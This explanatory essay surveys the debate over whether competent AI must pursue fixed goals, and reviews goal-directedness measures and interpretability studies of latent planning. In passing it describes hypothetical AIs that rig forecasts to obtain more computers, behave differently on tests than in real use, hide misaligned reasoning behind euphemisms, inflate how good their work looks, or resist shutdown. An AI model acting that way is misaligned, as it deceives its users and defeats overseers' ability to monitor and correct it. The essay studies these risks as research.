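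Christiano disagreed in the comments, arguing that a system might be very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X, or anything else, in the sense that matters for arguments about AI risk. He proposed looking at what happens when someone asks the system about Y instead. It might still want the same thing as before, or it might only be using procedures good at working out which actions lead to which consequences.

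Suppose a town uses an AI to plan its buses, and the AI forecasts the following results:

| Service | Passengers a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 9,000 | $40,000 |
| Every 20 minutes | 6,000 | $22,000 |
| None | 0 | $0 |

The planner recommends a bus every 10 minutes when asked how to carry the most passengers, closing the service when asked how to spend the least, and a bus every 20 minutes when asked how to carry the most passengers on a budget of $30,000. It uses the same forecasts and search each time. Only the scoring changes, and the question determines the scoring, so the first answer doesn't show that the planner favours carrying more passengers.

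If the planner had a goal of its own, its answers to different questions would all favour that goal. Suppose it secretly adds 100 passengers to the score of any plan that gives it more computers. One ten-minute timetable carries 9,050 people. Another carries 9,000 and requires a new data centre, where the planner would run. The planner scores them at 9,050 and 9,100 and recommends the second. The planner Christiano has in mind adds no such bonus. A single answer like this looks like a small forecasting error, but a few hundred answers that all favour more computers do not. Checking for this pattern works only if the planner answers test questions as it would answer real ones, and a planner with a secret goal could have a reason not to.

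Christiano concluded that if "wanting" X means only that a system proposes good, adaptable strategies for X when prompted, then people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. A planner that people can redirect may still propose terrible ways to reach a given target, and money and computing power would help it with nearly any target. But it would not be pursuing one hidden goal across tasks.

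Christiano did expect AI systems to develop goals. He thought a system that earns a lot of reward in many different settings is especially likely to end up wanting reward itself, or something that consistently went along with reward in training. He thought this tendency would increase as models became more competent, but saw no special connection with long tasks. Soares also expected future systems to want things more, but he based this on what long projects require, while Christiano based it on what training rewards.

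### Wanting whatever the prompt asks for

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who mostly sided with Soares, replied that a language model wants things once it has a suitable prompt, suitable training and a surrounding program that lets it act. He thought wanting came in degrees and expected later systems to have more of it. He agreed with Christiano that arguments about risk depend on people failing to notice or control what an AI wants, but he thought this failure should not be part of the definition of wanting. He separated the question of whether ability at long tasks goes together with wanting from the question of how visible and controllable an AI's wants would be by the time of AGI.

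Suppose the town lets its planner set the timetable and negotiate with the bus company. Kokotajlo would say that the planner wants passengers for as long as that is the goal in its prompt. Christiano would say that it doesn't yet want anything in the worrying sense, though the two could agree on everything it would do. Kokotajlo's wording has the advantage of separating evidence for a link between long tasks and wanting from evidence about whether the user could still redirect the agent. An agent that gets past one obstacle after another for its user provides only the first kind.

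The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended Christiano's side by pointing to the agents of 2023. People designed the prompts and the program around the model, and could read the agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. He saw no reason to expect hidden goals from that kind of agency. He added that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or from human engineering. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning to train agents, so it is now much less certain that his argument applies. Kokotajlo thought humanity would be in fairly good shape if an AI's written reasoning stayed faithful up to human-level ability and beyond. At the time, he was researching what happens if it doesn't, for example if a system uses euphemisms when it thinks about whether it is misaligned.

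Greenblatt also answered Soares's argument that an oracle returning one action at a time is itself the acting planner. He replied that such a system might want only to give a good answer. He imagined training an AI with an objective six months away by having a person rate how promising each hour of its work seems, without ever rewarding it for reaching the objective. Greenblatt thought this AI was far less likely to want the distant result than to want the rater's approval or some other stand-in. The whole arrangement could still reach the objective, much as a company can finish a project that few of its employees care about.

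An AI that wants approval still has a goal, and it may learn to make an hour's work look better than it is. But it gains nothing from a deception that takes weeks to work. However, the AI can do only as well as the rater's judgment of single steps allows, and Greenblatt left open how much performance would be lost.

### Goals that depend on context

In the exchange that opens *Context-dependent consequentialism*, MacDermott drew a different distinction, between a system that works towards one fixed goal in all contexts and a system that can work towards goals, where the context determines which goal it pursues, if any. He thought that high capability implied the second kind of system but not the first, and that the first was much more obviously dangerous. Gillen answered that the second kind was unstable.

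A context-dependent goal is one that a system pursues only in some situations or only by some methods. The bus planner's goals depend on the situation, because they change with the question. The AI that carries out a six-month research project but never thinks of breaking into a server pursues its goal only by some methods.

A rule against breaking into servers would usually have the same effect, but the AI's search could still produce a plan to break in, which the rule would then block. In MacDermott's AI, the idea never comes up. In his discussion with MacDermott, Gillen said that an AI with such a rule could exist and be stable, though he expected the rule to be about as hard to instil as the right goal.

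If a colleague's email mentions an unguarded server, the AI with the rule still rejects the idea of hacking it, but MacDermott's AI now considers the idea and may find that it scores well. On the other hand, an AI that wants the server and has a rule against hacking has a reason to look for methods the rule doesn't cover, such as persuading an administrator to give it access, whereas an AI that never thought of the server has no such reason.

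MacDermott used imagined training runs to argue that training can limit what a system considers without giving it a new goal. In one, a model learns to do difficult tasks while trainers penalise it for using the letter "g" in its written reasoning. The model would probably find ways around this, such as synonyms or a private spelling, but he expected it also to drift away from techniques with names like "graph aggregation", even though its goal had nothing to do with letters. Gillen agreed about problems with many solutions. If a problem had only one, he expected the model to find it however many g's it contained, because missing it would have lost the model too much reward in training.

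In another run, GPT-4 grades the model on how closely its ideas resemble the research style of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known AI researcher. MacDermott thought the grading would change which strategies the model considered, and might make it overlook effective ones, without making the style a goal. Gillen objected that this was a very specific prediction about the inside of a future AI. The same grades could produce a habit, a compulsion, a bias in memory, a real preference for the style, or a great respect for Schmidhuber that leads the model to adopt his style. These would look alike in training but could lead to different behaviour later.

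### What survives reflection

Gillen called context-dependent goals unstable because, he argued, competent research requires at least some long-term goals, and these give a system an incentive to merge or remove its other goals. He wrote that the strength of this incentive varies and that he was unsure how hard it is to remove an inconsistency. His example was an agent with the Schmidhuber style that notices what it has been missing, asks other researchers how they come up with their ideas, and practises imitating them for a while. If the style had been more like a goal, he added, the agent would plausibly keep it even after discovering that it interfered with another goal.

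This last remark limits Gillen's claim, because a restriction can survive reflection if the system cares about it. Goals that depend on context therefore need not be unstable. Gillen's argument is a reason to distrust restrictions that exist only as habits. MacDermott's research AI is restricted by habit, and making it care about the restriction raises again the difficulty that Gillen saw in instilling rules.

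For reflection to remove such a restriction, the AI has to notice what it never considers, see this as a fault, and change in a way that lasts. It is more likely to notice during long tasks. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* argues that long-horizon work requires an ability to "step back", and that this could disrupt any alignment that is not stable when a system reflects on its values. Most alignment work doesn't aim for that kind of stability. Even if an agent rarely reflects, it can still be likely to do so at least once during a long project. If it gets stuck 1,000 times, and each time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking what options it has been ignoring, the chance that it asks at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

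It is less clear that the AI would see a fault. A scientist who realises that they have never considered stealing a colleague's equipment doesn't usually conclude that their planning needs work. The research AI would see the server as a missed opportunity if it wants the project finished by any means, but would have nothing to correct if it wants to do the project the way researchers do. Reflection can reveal which goal the AI has, but Gillen's argument doesn't establish that it would be to finish the project by any means.

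The AI might also find that it can't tell what its goals are. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes a hypothetical future language model called SuperClaude, whose users give it goals they intend to be its top-level goals. Because its training has taught it to think carefully about such goals, it may discover that they are not its top-level goals, and that it is very uncertain what its top-level goals are. One of the essay's reasons for hope is that SuperClaude may be nice enough to choose good goals however long it reasons. It might also decide that it isn't very goal-directed, in which case reflection would leave its goals as they were instead of unifying them, as Gillen expected.

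## Is the claim true by definition or impossible to test?

An AI that completes a long project may be pursuing the same goal in every situation, the goal its user chose, or the approval of whoever rates its work. If all of these count as consequentialism, the claim that competence requires consequentialism may not rule anything out. Critics have objected that the claim is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict what an AI will do. They have also objected that nobody has named an observation that would count against it.

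### Three meanings of wanting

Soares's 2023 essay on long tasks and wanting is open to the complaint that its claim is true by definition, since he called the link between wanting and success at long tasks "almost tautological". By wanting "in the behaviorist sense", he meant only that an AI keeps reaching an outcome despite obstacles. In an illustration he borrowed from Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

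Suppose an AI has to get a turbine part from Hamburg to a power station in Chile by 1 June. A strike closes the port, so the AI books a ship from Rotterdam. The ship runs late, so it arranges air freight for the last stretch. An AI that does such jobs reliably "wants" the part to arrive in Soares's sense, because his definition of wanting describes this kind of success.

The example doesn't show how the AI found the new routes. It may have predicted where several routes would lead and chosen the best, or it may have a huge stock of responses such as "if a port closes, use the nearest open one". We also don't know what it would do if the power station cancelled the order. An AI with the same goal in every context would keep trying to deliver the part, or would have tried to prevent the cancellation, while an AI that takes its goal from the order would stop.

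An argument that relies on the word "want" can therefore slide from a safe claim to a contested one in three steps:

1. Success at long tasks full of obstacles implies consequentialism in the behavioural sense. This is nearly true by definition.
2. Consequentialism in the behavioural sense implies consequentialism in the structural sense, an outcome-directed search inside the system. This is an empirical claim.
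3. Consequentialism in the structural sense implies one goal that the system holds in all contexts. This is also empirical, and it is the most disputed of the three.

Hardly anyone rejects step 1. It assumes that long tasks bring surprises, since a system could complete a thousand-step task from memory if nothing ever went wrong, but both sides accept that real projects do bring them. Christiano objected that the step proves too little, because by this definition the language models of 2023 already wanted things. He couldn't see what Soares then meant by saying that AI showed little wanting. Soares had written that wanting comes in degrees, which answers Christiano's objection, but the other two steps still need to be proved.

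Soares's definition doesn't establish step 2, because he made no claim about an AI's internal states. He only found it hard to imagine a skilled and persistent planner without some fairly strong optimisation inside it. Yudkowsky accepts a loose form of step 2 that covers his cat, whose search is spread over past failures and adjustments. Gillen accepts step 2 for truly new tasks. Ngo and nostalgebraist also agree that hard problems require planning. MacDermott agrees that a research AI has to plan, but expects greater competence to come largely from better stored habits and evaluations.

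The two sides disagree about step 3. Soares imagines people trying to shut down an AI that has become very good at removing obstacles, and writes that they are "just another wrench" in its plans. This follows only if the AI is still pursuing its target when they tell it to stop. Bensinger and Gillen give reasons to expect goals to become more stable and unified, while Christiano, MacDermott and nostalgebraist doubt that competence requires stable, unified goals. Christiano called it a "sleight of hand" to say first that an AI wants whatever it achieves, and then that an AI that wants something will undermine people's safety measures. He thought most of the argument's force came from switching between these two meanings of "want".

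A commenter on the essay posed a dilemma about chess programs, which do nothing to stop someone from turning over the board in the middle of a game. Either the program wants to win, in which case we can't use that to predict what an AI will do in the real world, or it doesn't, in which case a system can plan well without wanting. Soares had said that chess programs show a certain kind of wanting, so he would say that the program wants to win, but only on the board. But then wanting can be confined to one domain, and he needs a further argument that it won't be in more capable systems.

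The first complaint is therefore right about step 1 but wrong about the claim as a whole, because steps 2 and 3 depend on arguments from Yudkowsky and his allies that could turn out to be wrong.

### Engines and the laws of thermodynamics

In their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed where in humans an explicit list of outcomes and scores could be. Yudkowsky defended the claim against people who think it applies only to machines with such a list. He compared them to an inventor who says his engine needn't obey thermodynamics because it isn't a Carnot engine like the one in the textbook.

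A Carnot engine is an idealised machine that takes in heat at a high temperature, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest at a low temperature. No heat engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. The limit is

efficiency ≤ 1 − T_cold / T_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, for example, an engine can turn at most half the heat into work. A steam turbine looks nothing like Carnot's machine, but the limit applies to it all the same. If some engine beat the limit, people could use it to drive a Carnot engine backwards, and the pair would move heat from cold to hot without any outside work, which never happens.

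Yudkowsky said that humans contain pieces that together imperfectly "shadow" consequentialism, and that human actions succeed only to the extent that those pieces do so. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the claim doesn't apply to an AI whose programmers never wrote down a utility function.

However, the comparison needs a law stating how much search, or how constant a goal, a system of any design must have to reach a given level of competence. The theorem of Richens and colleagues comes closest, but it is about world models, and nobody has proved a comparable result for search or for goals that stay the same in all contexts. The theorems on coherent choice don't provide such a law either, because any behaviour maximises some utility function unless one restricts what utility may depend on.

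Yudkowsky didn't claim that much certainty. On 14 September he told Ngo that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, they wouldn't be debating it, and he would simply say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Instead, he said that things looked a certain way and that people should watch for a miracle.

In a comment on the transcript, dxu took the comparison further, pointing out that the conservation of energy follows from a deeper fact, that the laws of physics don't change over time. Someone who understands the derivation can no longer coherently imagine a world like ours without conservation. So dxu thought critics should find a flaw in Yudkowsky's reasoning, or a relevant difference between AI and his examples, instead of asking for predictions. Ngo objected that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have also proposed deep theories that connect AGI with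 capitalism, symbolic logic or ethics, and by dxu's standard one would have to believe each of them until somebody refuted it. Ngo's objection is fair because physicists can check the derivation of energy conservation line by line, and nobody has published a derivation showing that competence requires search or a fixed goal.

### The exchange about predictions

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the second complaint on 14 September, when they debated what evidence supports expected utility theory as an account of how minds choose. Ngo asked whether the theory's successes in economics were important evidence. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because natural selection for running around the savannah had produced creatures that went to the moon.

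Ngo asked for successful predictions that someone had made using the theory. Yudkowsky replied that there were few, because people had already made all its deep predictions on shallower grounds. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. He argued that no other theory of the mind specifically implies this, even if a sceptic calls it common sense, and that without evolution, organisms might as well have wanted to roll down hills.

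When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky offered some everyday predictions. People will want some things more than others, and will prefer actions that probably lead to what they want most. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for a way round it. Ngo answered that deep theories usually explain things in unexpected areas. His example was probability theory, whose central limit theorem explains why the sum of many small independent influences tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky asked whether every algorithm that uses expected utility would then count as a success for his theory, such as those for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this would be too easy, and not very relevant to what goes on inside an AGI. Ngo found such examples better than nothing, but still unsatisfying.

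Yudkowsky said that there were only two major data points about general optimisation, natural selection and humans, so people have to reason from what they already know about those two. Ngo said that having so few cases was why it mattered that the theory had made no successful predictions about either. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and he thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky replied that someone lost in a forest has to guess which way is north without a tested theory of forests, but should hold the guess less confidently than if they had a map.

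Yudkowsky is right that old observations can count as evidence. What matters is how much more probable one theory makes them than its rival does:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | theory A) / P(observation | theory B).

Suppose the probability that people look for ways around a regulation that costs them money is 0.99 under expected utility theory and 0.01 under a theory that people want things at random. Observing this behavior then multiplies the odds of expected utility theory against the random theory by 99. But Ngo never denied that humans plan, so his view also predicts the behavior. If the probability under his view is also 0.99, the observation doesn't change the odds between his view and expected utility theory. Yudkowsky's everyday examples are therefore strong evidence that minds pursue outcomes, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI could do excellent science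 with few goals of its own.

Defenders of the theory could also reinterpret observations that seem to contradict it. Ngo pointed out that people often don't see their own principles, such as an instinct not to kill, as means to a goal. Yudkowsky replied that such people are unaware of their consequentialist structure, not departing from it. He may be right, since people often don't know why they do what they do. But if unawareness never counts as evidence against the theory, its defenders need to say what evidence would.

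Yudkowsky was aware of this danger. He feared that he would sound like someone who blames capitalism for everything and can stretch the explanation to fit any case. In the first conversation, he and Ngo had also agreed on a test for one part of his view, which was how to tell whether an AI has only memorised shallow patterns for affecting the world. Yudkowsky suggested giving it an example slightly outside its training data and watching it fail. He started to say that a model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle, then admitted that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown the two abilities to be awfully close together. The test can distinguish shallow patterns from deep ones, but it doesn't show whether the deep ones include a goal.

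### Bacteria and novels

In the comments on the September transcript, John Wentworth proposed predictions that biologists could check. A bacterium needs several resources, including energy, amino acids and fats for its membrane, and can often turn one substance into another and back. Doing both at once would waste energy, so the bacterium should suppress one of the reactions. Wentworth predicted more generally that, at any given time, one can assign a value to each substance such that the cell suppresses every reaction that turns more value into less.

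Consider three reactions that turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, each of which burns energy worth e. The cell should run a reaction only if the product is worth at least as much as everything that goes into it:

v(B) ≥ v(A) + e, v(C) ≥ v(B) + e, v(A) ≥ v(C) + e.

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3e, which is impossible if energy has any value. So at least one of the three reactions should be switched off, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's fruit trader should refuse one of the trades.

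An organism that stores something for later, such as fat, faces uncertainty about how much it will be worth. Suppose fat is worth 10 in a lean season and 1 in a mild one, and a quarter of the seasons the organism's ancestors faced were lean. The organism should then treat the fat as worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.25. The same weights, a quarter and three quarters, should also show up in how it manages its other reserves.

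Wentworth made these predictions before seeing any data on the question. He expected exceptions in cells' signalling networks, since a cell may burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to be able to respond quickly. If a bacterium did waste resources, he would look for a purpose that biologists had missed. Another commenter thought this sounded as if a false prediction wouldn't count against the theory. Wentworth replied that if researchers looked into the exception and found nothing new going on, that would be "a very big strike" against expected utility theory.

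The proposal shows that the theory is testable when someone specifies the resources in advance. But the proposed test checks only whether organisms avoid waste. A bacterium could pass it without predicting anything, so even a perfect result would support step 1 but not steps 2 or 3.

Turner asked for predictions about AI itself in his reply to Soares's 2023 essay. He expected AI systems to do long tasks without a general drive towards goals that stays the same across situations, and thought most of their agency would come from the surrounding program, which prompts the model to plan, criticise and carry on. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who didn't know which novel was which, or language models that usually agreed with such people.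 If that happened, he was 85% confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together these give about a 60% chance (0.70 × 0.85) that both would come true.

One commenter objected that Turner had been precise only about the easy half, and hadn't said what it means to be tool-like, which was the disputed part. Another thought that the line between tools and agents was as poorly understood as the line between living and non-living things, and that researchers needed many new insights before anyone could bet on it. Turner answered that judges could settle a bet without a theory. For instance, a group of AI researchers could rate how much a system seems to want things, and the bet could be left undecided if their answers were unclear. He also asked how Soares could tell that GPT-4 didn't want much if nobody knew what wanting would look like. If the question is too obscure to judge,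 as Soares's defenders say, then Soares can't report that present systems want little.

Christiano had likewise asked for a task that AI systems couldn't do before they wanted things. A commenter cited a prediction Soares had made elsewhere. Soares didn't expect that an upcoming model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would invent indirect answers, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, but it is about original thinking. A model that invented such an answer might still have no goals of its own, so the two sides would also need a way to measure goals.

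### Measuring goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed, in his account of the intentional stance, that people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it does. A thermostat meets this standard only weakly, since two rules predict its behavior just as well as attributing beliefs and goals to it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a numerical measure. MacDermott, the first author, later debated with Gillen.

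Their measure compares two ways of predicting a system's choices. One assumes that it chooses at random among its n options. The other assumes that it tends to choose whatever leads to a high value of some utility function U. For a single decision d in situation s, the second prediction is

p_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s)),

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of the choice and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β reflects how consistently the system chooses what U ranks higher, and at β = 0 the prediction is the same as random choice. The system's goal-directedness towards U is

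MEG = the highest value, over all β, of E[ln p_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)],

where E is the average over the system's actual choices. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, since for each level of success the prediction is as random as possible.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves in one of those directions. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random choice, so MEG, the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as strongly.

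The formula can also distinguish a fixed goal from one that depends on context. Suppose there is cheese on one side and water on the other, and a signal indicates each equally often. A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 0.69 towards cheese and 0 towards obeying the signal, and these scores are reversed for a mouse that always fetches what the signal indicates. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues point out that the formula fully captures an agent's response to instructions only if utility may depend on the instruction. The formula therefore provides a numerical version of Christiano's question about whether an AI still wants X when someone asks it for Y.

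The measure avoids the trivial result that every system pursues something, but only if researchers choose the variables well. Any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output text would be uninformative. A system can't score above 0 towards something it can't influence. In a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind, scores fell towards 0 as the researchers made an agent's moves more random. Scores for the intended goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying.

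Two of the measure's limits matter most for the dispute about step 3. It describes behaviour only in the situations where researchers observe the system, so an AI that obeys every signal in the laboratory might still have a different goal elsewhere. It also can't always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow, it must score at least as high towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. Researchers therefore needn't wait a week to find evidence of planning, but they can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the agent has a goal for any later time.

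Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They ask whether a mouse heading for cheese wants that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go if it couldn't eat until tomorrow. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves, so random movement looks like perfect pursuit. Whether the measure handles this case depends on how researchers define the outcomes the mouse can affect. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to predict what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason to specify the goal when discussing an AI's goal-directedness. But both sides could agree on the variables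 before an experiment and still predict different scores, so the claim can still be tested.

An agent may also score low because it lacks ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first estimates an agent's abilities and then how fully it uses them for a given task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* instead compares an agent's performance on different versions of a grid. The researchers found no significant change when they rotated or mirrored the grid or swapped the start with the goal, which doesn't make the task harder. The agent did worse on larger grids with more walls. So it was consequentialist in the behavioural sense on grids within its ability, and its failures on the harder ones needn't mean that it had stopped pursuing the goal. The researchers also examined its internal states,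 because a system with a different goal might behave as its makers want for as long as doing so serves that goal.

### Observations that would separate the views

Yudkowsky's claim is about systems that solve many novel problems, so his defenders can dismiss a negative result by saying that the system wasn't capable enough. Critics can likewise attribute a positive result to a prompt or to a badly designed reward. A fair test needs both sides to agree beforehand on how capable the system must be, which outcomes to measure and what its instructions allow. The rival views then lead to different expectations:

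| Observation | If search and goals are general | If they are tied to contexts |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets a kind of obstacle that was absent from its training | It often finds a way past at the first attempt | It succeeds mainly where a familiar tactic applies |
| Users give it hundreds of tasks with unrelated goals | Its errors lean towards a common outcome, such as more computers for itself | Its errors have no common direction |
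| The user cancels a task halfway through | It tends to continue or to work against the cancellation | It stops |
| It knows of an effective means that nobody offered | It uses such means in situations as unfamiliar as the research it can do | It stops using them well before its research ability runs out |
| Developers remove the program that prompts it to plan and continue | It still steers towards a distant outcome | It answers single questions but doesn't pursue the project |

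## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is searching or drawing on a large stock of stored responses, so they have looked for search inside networks whose designers didn't build it in. These studies test whether systems that are consequentialist in the behavioural sense are also consequentialist in the structural sense.

The researchers use two methods to study a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. The first is to fit a probe, a simple formula that is trained on examples to predict something from the activations, such as where a game-playing agent will go next. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, the researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour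 changes to match.

### Planning without writing anything down

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the input passes once through all the network's layers, which is called a forward pass. Any planning that the model doesn't write down has to happen in these passes.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps of planning a model can do in a single pass through the network. They gave models a list of connections forming a star, with several branches of equal length running out from a central point. The model had to name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model can choose correctly only by tracing the connections between the centre and the target. They scored only the final answer during training, and trained each model on branches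 of a single length.

A small network with 1.6 million parameters learned to handle three steps. The vastly larger GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five after further training. GPT-5.4 reached seven when the researchers showed it some examples and switched off its written reasoning. They couldn't train GPT-5.4 on the task, so it might be capable of more. When the small network solved graphs with three or more branches, it relied mostly on the connections along the path from the target back to the centre. This suggests it had learned a form of backchaining.

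The models had more trouble discovering this method than using it. Those trained on branches of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet some trained on shorter branches could then handle branches of eight. A network that can trace only part of the path is no more likely to answer correctly than one that guesses, so gradient descent doesn't reinforce partial progress. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead because their training included short problems as well as long ones.

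A theoretical result also suggests that the design of these networks doesn't prevent them from planning further ahead. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each layer can combine information from anywhere in the input. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, and proves that gradient descent can find it from well-chosen examples of written reasoning. With eight layers, it can look 33 steps ahead. The small eight-layer network in *The Depth Ceiling* learned to plan only three steps ahead, though its task and training were different.

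Premise 3 therefore depends on what the training contains. Gradient descent can find a general method when the training includes easier problems that lead up to it, but may miss the method otherwise. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, but mid-sized models trained on it still do poorly at combining even two facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The test gave three people's birth years and three statements, each saying that two people were born in the same year. It then asked for a birth year that the model could only find by combining two of these facts. Most models scored close to one in three, the rate expected from guessing. The largest were beginning to do better, but lost most of their advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

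### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2021, Ngo used the example of writing a poem while planning only a few words ahead. Several groups have since tested language models on rhyming couplets, where it helps to know how a line will end before starting it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations that represented "rabbit" were present before it wrote this line. When the researchers changed them, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

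Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned these two effects into a definition. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and a suitable lead-in. They first tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model can correctly continue this with "an" only if it has already selected a word like "accountant".

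The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen found activations that represented the upcoming noun and set them to zero, which made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these activations by five often corrected the error. Even the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed, had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

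The couplets gave a weaker result. The largest Qwen-3 model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the activations for one rhyme with those for another, the model ended the line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line led up to that rhyme no better than the original line did.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that probes can be misleading here. They studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme, though the true figure could be between 48% and 78% because the test used only five pairs of prompts. In all the other models, the change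 had almost no effect, because they took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it. Ma and Rui report that Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar result for most open models with up to 30 billion parameters, using a different method of altering activations.

### Search in the written text

Current models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, so they can search in that text as well as within a forward pass. A forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential operations, but a model that writes down an intermediate result can build on it in later passes.

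Rohin Shah, who took part in the 2021 conversations, later worked on making this limit precise. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. Any longer chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Relatedly, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that when a task's steps have to follow one another, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens, and padding the text with meaningless tokens doesn't help.

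When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out how they traced the path back from the target, the models solved 20-step star graphs after only 20 training updates. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most gains in ability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a single pass.

A language model could therefore search for actions by their outcomes even if none of its forward passes contained a search. Each pass might only suggest or judge an option, as a stored response, while the text recorded what the model had tried. Someone who examined only the network would then miss the search. Training can improve this kind of search. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a transformer that explores a branching tree it can't see as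 a whole. To succeed, the transformer has to learn when to try a new branch, when to turn back and how to avoid repeating itself.

But a model can write down a search and then not use it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using the four-in-a-row game in which van Opheusden and colleagues had measured human planning. They had 27 language models play one another in 1,404 games. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they used GPT-5 to extract every move and reply each model had considered, producing 9,696 search trees.

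They then asked how each tree led to a move. Let h measure how good the board looks immediately after a move, and let r be its value after the opponent's best reply, worked out in the same way from any further moves in the tree. The value of the move is

V = (1 − γ) · h + γ · r,

where γ is the weight that the model gives to what comes later. Suppose that move A looks strong, with h = 5, but allows a reply that brings the value down to −3, while move B has h = 3 and r = 2. A player with γ = 0 chooses A, and one with γ = 1 chooses B.

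The best-fitting γ was close to 0 for every language model that Chen and colleagues could analyse this way, meaning that the models wrote about possible replies but chose moves as if they had ignored them. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a formula with look-ahead predicted people's moves better than one without it. The language models also looked only 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both sides' moves, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and looking further ahead made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this.

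Chen and colleagues confirmed the result by deleting parts of three models' reasoning and having the models choose again. Without the passages about the move they had chosen, the models chose a different move on 32 to 60% of turns, depending on the model. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate effects brought that rate below 5%. Restoring the deeper look-ahead as well lowered it by at most about two more percentage points.

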